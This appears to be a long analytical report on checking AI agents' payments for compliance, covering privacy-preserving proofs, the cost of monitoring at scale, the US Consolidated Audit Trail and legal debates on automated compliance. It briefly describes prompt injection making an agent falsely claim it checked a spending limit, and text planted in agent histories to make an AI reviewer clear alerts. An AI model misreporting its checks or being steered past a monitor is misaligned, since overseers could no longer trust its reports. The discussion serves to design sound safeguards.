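The simplest way to protect data is not to send it. In Project Hertha, the payment system found nearly as many illicit accounts as the banks did, although it had only five fields per payment and no names. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that many real payment systems also receive names and addresses, so a real operator would have to choose to limit the fields, as the researchers did.

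For its log, the Lyon firm listed the fields that each rule requires, and it can reuse that list. None of the four rules requires the rejected quotes.

### Pseudonyms and one-time addresses

A pseudonym replaces a name with a code, but the remaining data can still identify the firm. The Milan supplier knows it received €4,000 on 2, 16 and 30 March. If it can search a database of coded payments, it can find the one customer with that pattern and then read everything else that customer bought. The GDPR still treats coded data as personal for anyone who can reasonably link it back to a person.

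A new code for every payment would prevent this, but then a checker couldn't add up the payments to apply R4. *SpexPay* (2026), a payment system for sharing radio spectrum, uses credentials that contain a hidden identifier to address a similar problem. A user can prove that two credentials contain the same identifier without revealing it. A purchasing system could use such a proof to show that three payments belong to one firm, though the checker would then know they are linked.

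The problem is worse on a public blockchain, where anyone can read every payment. AESP, Wang's design for agents' cryptocurrency wallets, offers three levels of privacy. At the lowest, the agent pays from its main address. At the middle level, it uses one separate address for all its outgoing payments on a given blockchain. At the highest, it derives a new address from a secret master key for every transaction. An observer who sees only these addresses can't tell that they have the same owner.

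The link reappears when money moves between a one-time address and the firm's main wallet, known as the vault. To make transfers back to the vault harder to match by timing, AESP schedules them every four hours on average, varies the interval by up to 30%, shuffles the addresses and processes them in batches of five, with gaps of 10 to 60 minutes. But each transfer still shows the vault as its destination. Wang therefore doesn't claim that AESP makes payments unlinkable in general. Wang has planned a test with 1,000 transactions but hasn't published results. The amounts also remain visible, so three payments of exactly €4,000 would still stand out.

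For its own audits, the firm keeps an encrypted tag for each payment that records the agent, the policy and the address. It can also archive these tags in permanent public storage. That would be a poor choice for personal data, because the firm couldn't delete a tag later and would have to rely on nobody ever obtaining the key.

### Checking locally and analysing jointly

The firm can also keep the data and have its gate send the bank only a signed attestation that the payment complies with R1. The bank learns nothing about the order, but it has to trust whoever signed. A signature from the agent itself would be weak evidence because, as Gopalakrishna points out, prompt injection can make an agent falsely claim to have checked a limit. Fixed code in a gate is harder to fool, but if the firm itself is the suspect, the signature should come from a bank or another outsider.

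Local checks don't work when the evidence is spread across several institutions. Suppose the Lyon firm makes one €4,000 payment from each of three banks, and the banks want to know the total without telling each other their amounts. The first bank adds a secret random number, say 61,250, to its 4,000 and passes on 65,250. The second adds its own 4,000 and passes on 69,250, and the third does the same and returns 73,250 to the first. The first bank subtracts its secret number and announces the total, €12,000.

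In the simple version, the first and third banks could work out the second bank's amount by comparing the number the second bank received with the number it sent. Real systems for this kind of joint analysis, called secure multi-party computation, use larger random numbers and better protection against cheating, but even they can't detect whether a bank entered the right amount. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, but it is usually much slower than ordinary calculation.

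### Proving a total without showing the amounts

With a zero-knowledge proof, the firm can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the Lyon firm and its bank have agreed on a monthly cap of €15,000 for the firm's purchasing agent. The firm wants to show an outside auditor that the three payments stay under the cap without revealing their amounts.

It first makes a commitment to each payment, which works like a sealed envelope. For an amount m, the firm picks a secret random number r and publishes:

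C = g^m h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers in a system of arithmetic where multiplying is easy but recovering an exponent is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible. C reveals nothing about m, because for every possible amount, some r gives the same C. The firm also can't later claim a different amount, since finding another m and r that give C would require an exponent that nobody can compute. This scheme is called a Pedersen commitment.

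In this toy example, g is 2, h is 3, and amounts are in thousands of euros. After each multiplication, we keep only the remainder from dividing by 47.

| Payment | Amount m (secret) | Random r (secret) | Commitment C (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 4 | 5 | 34 |
| 16 March | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| 30 March | 4 | 9 | 28 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 21 | 6 |

The three amounts are equal, but their commitments look unrelated. The check then runs as follows:

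1. The auditor multiplies 34 × 24 × 28 and gets a remainder of 6. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 6 is a commitment to the sum of the payments.
2. The auditor divides g^15 by 6, which in this arithmetic gives 25. This is a commitment to 15 minus the sum, the unused part of the cap. The auditor doesn't know that its value is 3.
3. The firm proves that the value inside 25 lies between 0 and 15. This is called a range proof.

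The firm can build the range proof by writing 3 in binary, as 0011. It commits to each of the four digits, proves that each is 0 or 1 without revealing which, and shows that the digits combine to give the value hidden in the commitment 25. If the payments had totalled €16,000, the unused part would be −1. Exponents in this toy system repeat every 23 steps, so −1 is the same as 22. Four binary digits can't represent a number above 15, so the firm would have no valid proof.

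The firm also has to prove that each payment's amount is in range. Otherwise it could invent a fourth "payment" of −€4,000 and bring an excessive total back under the cap. The Lyon check therefore needs four range proofs, one for each payment and one for the unused part. Anyone could break the toy system by trying all 23 exponents, and large sums could wrap around. Real systems have about 10^76 exponents, which prevents both problems.

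Gopalakrishna built a working system on the same principle, though for a single amount. In its main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is below a $10 million cap without revealing the order's actual size, $7.35 million. Each proof applies to one request and one order, so the agent can't reuse it. The organisation's governance team signs the cap, which stops the agent from choosing a looser one.

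Gopalakrishna cites a 2024 EU regulation on digital identity wallets that names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a statement about a person without revealing the data behind it.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers only the payments that the firm committed to. If the agent made a fourth payment of €4,000 from a company card and the firm left it out, the true total would be €16,000 and the proof would still be valid. The auditor needs a complete list from someone other than the firm to rule this out. The bank could sign a statement that the account made exactly three payments in March, but that statement wouldn't cover a card from another bank.

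The commitments may also contain the wrong amounts. The firm could seal €2,000 in an envelope for a €4,000 payment, and the arithmetic would still be correct. The best remedy is for the bank to make or sign the commitments, because it knows what it paid. Gopalakrishna also proposes running the proof software in protected hardware that certifies which program read the amount. The prototype uses a simulated certificate authority, so it hasn't yet shown that this works on real hardware. The program would also need a secure connection to the bank's records, or someone could feed it false data.

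The proof doesn't hide that a check took place. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of cap checks could reveal that a client is trading heavily. An auditor could also narrow down the firm's total by asking for proofs against different caps. If the firm can prove that its total is below €13,000 but not below €12,000, the auditor learns that it lies between the two. About 21 such questions would be enough to find any total up to €15,000 to the nearest cent, so the firm should agree to only one cap in advance.

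Finally, checking a cap doesn't establish whether the agent followed the other rules. The same three commitments don't show whether the supplier is under sanctions, whether the parts exist or why the agent paid in instalments.

### How long the proofs take

Simple range proofs are now fast enough to use during a payment, but proofs about longer histories are not:

| What the proof shows | Time to create | Time to verify |
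|---|---|---|
| An amount is in a 32-bit range (Gopalakrishna) | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Two credentials share a hidden identifier (*SpexPay*) | 45.9 ms | 84.6 ms |
| Where cryptocurrency came from | 37 seconds | 1.5 ms |

The first row is for Bulletproofs, a method that produces compact range proofs, run on one ordinary processor core. The proof is 608 bytes. A 32-bit range covers amounts in cents up to €42.9 million, more than the Lyon firm needs. Gopalakrishna gives 6.2 ms as the time for a whole cap check, but a cap check must prove two ranges and the proof's size matches a single range, so the full check may take up to twice as long. The simpler digit-by-digit method took about 750 ms to create a proof and slightly longer to verify it.

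Bulletproofs can also combine several ranges into one proof. The Lyon check needs four ranges. A combined proof for four 64-bit ranges was 800 bytes and took 4.3 ms to verify. Creating it would take roughly 45 ms, since creation time grows about in proportion to the number of ranges.

The last row comes from *Proof of Source of Funds* (2026), whose prototype follows cryptocurrency through up to eight transfers. Taking 37 seconds to create a proof is too slow for an instant payment, but the firm could create it in advance and the recipient could verify it almost immediately. Proving what a language model did takes longer. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, so the Lyon firm can't yet prove quickly enough for a payment that a particular model, given particular quotes, chose the Milan supplier.

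## Volume, speed and cost

The Lyon firm makes only a few large payments a month, so taking 37 seconds to create a proof for each is no burden. Creating such a proof for each of a million agent payments a day would require about 430 processors running around the clock. Most checks need far less computing, but some also need a person's time, which is harder to increase than computing power.

### A million payments a day

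Checking involves four kinds of work: recording what happened, running mechanical tests, having a language model judge what those tests can't decide, and having people review alerts.

| Work | For one payment | For a million payments |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing a log record | 0.8 ms | 13 minutes of processing |
| Mechanical tests | 8.3 ms | 2.3 hours of processing |
| A model reading the agent's history | 30,000 tokens | 30 billion tokens |
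| Human review | 15 minutes if there is an alert | 2,598 staff hours for 10,392 alerts |

The first two times come from prototypes by Rhodes and Kang and by Nian and colleagues. The number of alerts comes from the base-rate calculation, in which 0.04% of payments were illicit and the test misclassified 1% of illicit payments and 1% of legitimate ones. The 30,000 tokens and the 15 minutes are assumptions.

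Mechanical tests take little computing. A million payments a day is about 12 a second, and a server that spends 8.3 milliseconds on each can check 120 a second. It would fall behind only at peak times, when a second server could help. Several servers can check different firms' payments at once, and only payments that share a budget have to be checked one after another.

Storage costs little too. A history of 30,000 tokens takes up about 120 kilobytes as text, so a million histories a day would fill about 44 terabytes in a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping that year's histories would cost about $880 a month, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete them.

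The model is more expensive. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, reading every history once costs $30,000 a day, or 3 cents a payment. That is negligible for a €4,000 instalment, but it is about four times the median payment of $0.007 in Srivastava and Paul's x402 data. The model may also take up to 30 seconds to respond, so it can't reliably finish within the 10 seconds the EU allows for an instant payment. It would have to read the order before the agent pays, or the history afterwards.

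Human review limits the whole system. If each analyst spends seven hours a day on alerts, 2,598 hours of review a day require 371 analysts. At $50 an hour, they cost about $130,000 a day, or $328 for each illicit payment they find. The operator can rent more computers within minutes, but hiring and training analysts takes months. With only 200 analysts, the backlog would grow by almost 4,800 alerts a day, and after a month about 144,000 payments would be waiting for review.

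### Cheaper reading and AI reviewers

The model's share of the cost grows with the number of policies. If it rereads each history for each of eight policies, it reads 240 billion tokens a day, which at the same price costs more than the analysts. Checking eight policies with the stored ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues tested takes about a fifth of the tokens, which would reduce the total to 48 billion. A model still has to read the full history once to write each ledger, so the ledger saves tokens only when it is reused for more than one policy.

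Giving the model all eight policies at once would use even fewer tokens, roughly 30 billion. But if the firm added a ninth policy in June, the model would have to reread every history since January. With ledgers, the firm could check the new policy against the ones it already had, though they might lack details the policy needs.

An operator can save much more by having a model read only the histories behind the alerts. This uses 312 million tokens a day and costs about $312. If this AI reviewer clears 90% of the flagged payments that are lawful and 5% of those that are illicit, about 1,376 alerts remain for people to check. Checking them takes 344 hours instead of 2,598, and 27% of them involve illicit payments.

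The reviewer would also have let 20 illicit payments through, and these are hard to find. If analysts recheck 2% of the cleared alerts, they open 180 a day and find a missed payment about once every two or three days. At that rate, they would need weeks to notice that the reviewer had become worse. An attacker could make it worse by planting text in an agent's history that persuades the reviewer to clear the alert.

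### Existing systems of this size

A million payments a day is small for a national payment system. India's UPI handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025, roughly 645 million a day, and its operator allows banks 15 seconds to respond to a payment request. Mechanical tests taking 8.3 milliseconds per payment would keep 62 servers busy at that volume. If 1% of the payments triggered an alert, as in the example, reviewing the alerts would take about 240,000 analysts. A system of that size can send only a tiny share of its payments to human reviewers.

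Italy's invoicing platform received about 2 billion invoices in 2019, its first year of general use, or more than 5 million a day. It can process them automatically because it checks only their form.

Coinbase counted more than 100 million x402 payments between the protocol's launch in May 2025 and that December, an average of nearly half a million a day. A million agent payments is therefore a realistic volume, but each may be tiny. A million payments of $0.007 are worth $7,000, and reviewing the alerts would cost $130,000, almost 19 times as much. For payments like these, reviewing an account's whole month makes more sense than reviewing any single payment.

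### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators have already tried to record almost everything that traders and their software do. Their system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), took 12 years to complete and has cost several times what they expected.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 led to the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Nearly $1 trillion of stock market value briefly disappeared that day, and some shares fell to $1 while others rose above $100,000. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, recalls that the SEC needed months to reconstruct what had happened, largely because it lacked the data. Schiffrin works for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation.

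Regulators had several sources of trading data at the time, but none covered the whole market. They could ask brokers for executed trades through electronic blue sheets, which left out orders changed or cancelled before a trade. FINRA's audit trail received nothing directly from the exchanges. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single system. It approved their plan in 2016, and they reported in July 2024 that the system was fully in place, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

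Brokers and exchanges report each time an order is received, transferred to another firm or market, changed, cancelled or executed. The CAT links these reports through a chain of identifiers. If a broker splits one order into several, they all remain linked to the original, which is what a checker needs for R4. Regulators also use the cancelled orders to look for spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders without meaning to fill them. Like the refused €12,000 payment in Lyon, a cancelled order can reveal a plan that isn't visible in the completed transactions.

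FINRA (2026) says that the CAT has strengthened detection and is essential for finding manipulation and insider trading that span several markets. As one of the main users, FINRA is well placed to judge, but it isn't neutral, because one of its subsidiaries operates the CAT.

### Ten times the expected volume

The 2016 plan provided for 58 billion records a day. In 2024, the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated the annual running cost at $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was $249 million. An order by the SEC (2026) blames the difference largely on growth in trading, and gives the operating company's figures for cloud computing. These make it possible to work out the cost per event:

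| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

At the CAT's 2024 rate, recording a million agent payments a day, with 20 events each, would cost about $18 a day. A smaller system would cost more per event, and agent messages take up more space than stock quotes. Still, the figures suggest that the CAT became expensive because it recorded so many events, even though each one cost almost nothing.

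Much of the later saving came from relaxing requirements. The SEC allowed simpler processing of quotes from options dealers, cheaper storage for files more than 15 days old, and deletion of test data after three months. It also relaxed the requirement to link orders by noon on the day after the trade. The 2025 budget fell to $188 million by November, and the 2026 budget started at $156 million. In March 2026, the SEC approved further changes that the operating company expected to save $55–73 million a year.

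The operating company had prepared a larger package worth $70–90 million a year, but decided not to submit it after industry groups warned that parts of it would raise brokers' own costs. Comparisons of checking systems for agents should therefore include firms' reporting costs as well as the central budget.

### Investors' names and unpaid bills

The CAT's designers meant it to include details such as investors' names, addresses and social security numbers, but the SEC removed these in stages. In 2020, it dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US investors. In January 2026, it ended the collection of names and addresses for everyone and required the deletion of those already stored, which should save $7–9 million a year. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across brokers,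 but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

This didn't end the dispute. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after a leak of SEC case files, the American Securities Association called for removing the codes as well. The association argued that the leak proved the danger of holding personal data. Its chief executive has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The leak is evidence about how well the SEC protects data, but it doesn't show that anyone broke into the CAT.

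The dispute over funding has been harder to settle. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that over $500 million has been spent on building the system, and that a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order for violating the law on how agencies make decisions. The SEC approved a new funding model in March 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). By 24 March, opponents had challenged it in the same appeals court. A separate class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to order the CAT at all.

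The system had little regular income. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) projected $15.1 million in fees for the whole year, less than the $21.4 million it listed for cloud hosting in the first quarter. The exchanges and FINRA have lent the company money to cover its costs.

FINRA blames how the system is governed. Each of the plan's 28 members has one vote, and major decisions need 19 votes. Four exchange groups hold 21 of the votes, so two groups can be enough to block a major decision. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of US share trading that happens off exchanges. Eleven years after first proposing a way to fund the CAT, the members still have no permanent funding model.

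The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that the funding model led to cost overruns. This is plausible because the SEC could demand features without paying for them, but the volume was also ten times the forecast, so the funding model can't be the whole explanation.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would fund the operation, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Randall writes that the change would cut annual costs by more than $100 million. But the 2026 budget was already $93 million below the first 2025 budget, so much of that saving probably predates the proposal. Having Congress fund the system would shift the cost from brokers to taxpayers without reducing it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes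 Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, and the present arrangement continues in the meantime.

A record of agents' transactions could have the same problem if one authority decided what firms must report and others paid the cost. It could also grow in the same way. An agent can request a thousand quotes before it buys anything, so a rule requiring firms to report every quote would produce far more data than one covering only orders, refusals and payments.

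### Compliance at almost no cost

Some legal scholars expect AI to eliminate most of these costs. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Paul Ohm (2025) predicts that the cost of complying with regulation will fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm argues that most compliance work is fairly routine legal work. Experiments have found that language models help law students work faster and usually better, so he reasons that they should help even more with simpler tasks. He also reviews the duties in the EU's AI Act, such as keeping technical documentation and assessing datasets, and concludes that a model could do at least part of each one.

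The prediction covers only the compliance burden, which Ohm defines as the work of finding out what a rule requires and showing that the firm has met it. This excludes the cost of behaving differently. If R2 stops the Lyon firm from buying in Milan and the next supplier charges €2,000 more, the compliance burden includes searching the sanctions list but not the extra €2,000.

Ohm also accepts some exceptions. Running AI agents costs money and uses energy, and vague rules will be hard to automate. So will rules that require people to deal with each other, such as a duty to consult the public or have a board examine a decision. Ohm argues that if language models make too many mistakes for this work, as sceptics think, those mistakes would strengthen the case for regulating AI. That may be true, but a stronger case for regulation wouldn't make compliance cheaper.

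Growth in volume may also be a problem for the prediction. The CAT's cloud fees per event fell by 30% in two years, but the total hardly changed because the number of events grew by 41%. If agents make it easy to place ten times as many orders, a firm can pay less for each check and still spend more on checking.

### Rules that wait for the tools

O'Keefe and Frazier (*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, 2026) agree with Ohm about the direction of costs but expect larger costs to remain. They write mainly about laws for AI developers and, unlike Ohm, count the cost of redesigning a product as a compliance cost. Their agreement with each other is more interesting because they generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI. O'Keefe also led the work on law-following agents.

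They expect AI agents to take over many computer tasks, such as following changes in the law, filing reports and testing other AI systems. Agents can't guard a data centre, replace people where a rule requires human input, or shorten a waiting period. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, the delay would cost the same however good their software was. A rule that a manager must read each large order would have a similar effect on the Lyon firm.

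Their other difference with Ohm is about timing. If a law takes effect in 2027 and the software that makes it cheap arrives in 2029, firms bear two years of high costs. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a law takes effect only once suitable software exists. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of AI models that would make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. It would come into force a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could tell which models the law covers. The tool would have to meet these conditions, whose figures are only illustrative:

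- It wrongly includes at most 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does.
- It costs at most $10,000 per model.
- Every firm subject to the law can get it on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

These error limits might be acceptable for the few models that cost enough to fall under such a law. They would work badly for payments, because they would allow the test that produced the 10,392 alerts, almost all of which were wrong. The price limit wouldn't help, because it covers the cost of the tool but not of the 371 analysts. A trigger for agent payments should therefore limit the total cost per payment, including the cost of reviewing false alarms.

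O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could delay a law for too long if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. Officials would also find it hard to measure how much a tool saves the firms that use it. The delay could be harmful in the case of agents, because a firm whose agents already spend money would not have to follow the rule until someone built the checker. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring cheap mechanical tests immediately and applying the trigger only to rules that need a model's judgment.

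They also suggest rewarding firms that use an approved tool, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they complied. A firm that gave the tool false or incomplete information, for instance by leaving out the company card, would lose this protection.

### Small firms and conflicting laws

O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. The burden is usually heavier for small firms because part of the cost is fixed. If a gate costs €20,000 a year to set up and maintain, a workshop whose agent places 500 orders a year pays €40 per order, while a retailer with a million orders pays 2 cents.

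Ohm expects cheap AI consultancies to bring compliance to small businesses too, at almost no cost. That could work for the gate, since 2,000 workshops could share one provider and pay €10 each if the total cost stayed the same. Each firm would still have its own work to do, such as deciding who may approve what. If the shared gate misapplied a rule, all 2,000 workshops would break that rule at the same time. O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to make sure several vendors compete, mainly to keep prices down, but having several vendors would also limit the damage from one vendor's mistake.

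Lawmakers often protect small firms by exempting them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An exemption for firms whose agents spend less than €1 million a year would be easier to abuse, because an operator could divide its agents among several companies to keep each below the limit. Subsidising the gate for small firms instead would avoid giving operators a reason to split their agents up this way.

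Agents that buy across borders also face different national laws. The EU's 27 countries give 702 possible combinations of a seller's country and a different buyer's country, and the gate would need 702 tests if each combination needed its own. With a common invoice format and rules that treat the two countries separately, it might need only 54, one for each country as seller and one as buyer. Each test also needs updating whenever the law it checks changes.

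Software can't resolve a conflict between two laws. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, including some on trade with Cuba. If the Lyon firm belongs to an American group, US law may prohibit a purchase, while EU law bars the firm from using those sanctions as a reason to refuse it. No decision would then satisfy both laws, but a gate can detect the conflict and send the order to a lawyer.

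Cheap compliance may even increase such differences. Ohm warns that lawmakers who assume software will handle compliance could write rules too complex for people to understand. Businesses would also put less pressure on countries to agree on common rules. The Lyon manager would then be responsible for a gate whose decisions neither the manager nor the tax inspector could follow without an AI's explanation.

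### Regulators' own agents

Regulators can use agents too. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's AI asking a regulator's AI for guidance and getting an answer almost immediately. The purchasing agent in Lyon could describe the order and ask whether French or Italian VAT applies if an employee fits the parts to a machine in Turin. A signed answer would be useful evidence in a later audit if the agent had described the facts correctly.

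Firms might be reluctant to send such questions to the authority that could fine them. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest a system that stores each firm's information securely and lets human officials read it only if it becomes relevant to a dispute. The tax authority would have to convince firms that the system works this way, which may be difficult in France after the thefts of 2026.

Instant answers could also help people who want to evade the rules. An operator could ask about hundreds of invented orders until it found the largest payment that the system wouldn't flag. The regulator could limit the number of questions, require the principal's identity, and refuse to reveal the thresholds it uses to choose audits. It would still have to answer honest questions about the law, which can look like questions from someone trying to evade it.

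Agents may also help regulators write rules. O'Keefe and Frazier expect companies' AI systems to draft detailed comments on many versions of a proposed rule, and the regulator's AI to analyse them. Before adopting R4, for example, the regulator could learn that the rule's wording would stop ordinary instalment plans. But large companies could send thousands of versions of the same objection, so the regulator would need to judge the arguments rather than count the comments.

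O'Keefe and Frazier think many government tasks should remain exclusively human. Volume makes it difficult to keep a person responsible for the rest. If a regulator's agent answered one question for each of a million payments a day and got 1% wrong, it would give 10,000 wrong answers daily. Officials could not read every answer, so the law would need a rule on whether a firm that relied on a wrong one owes the tax, a penalty or neither.
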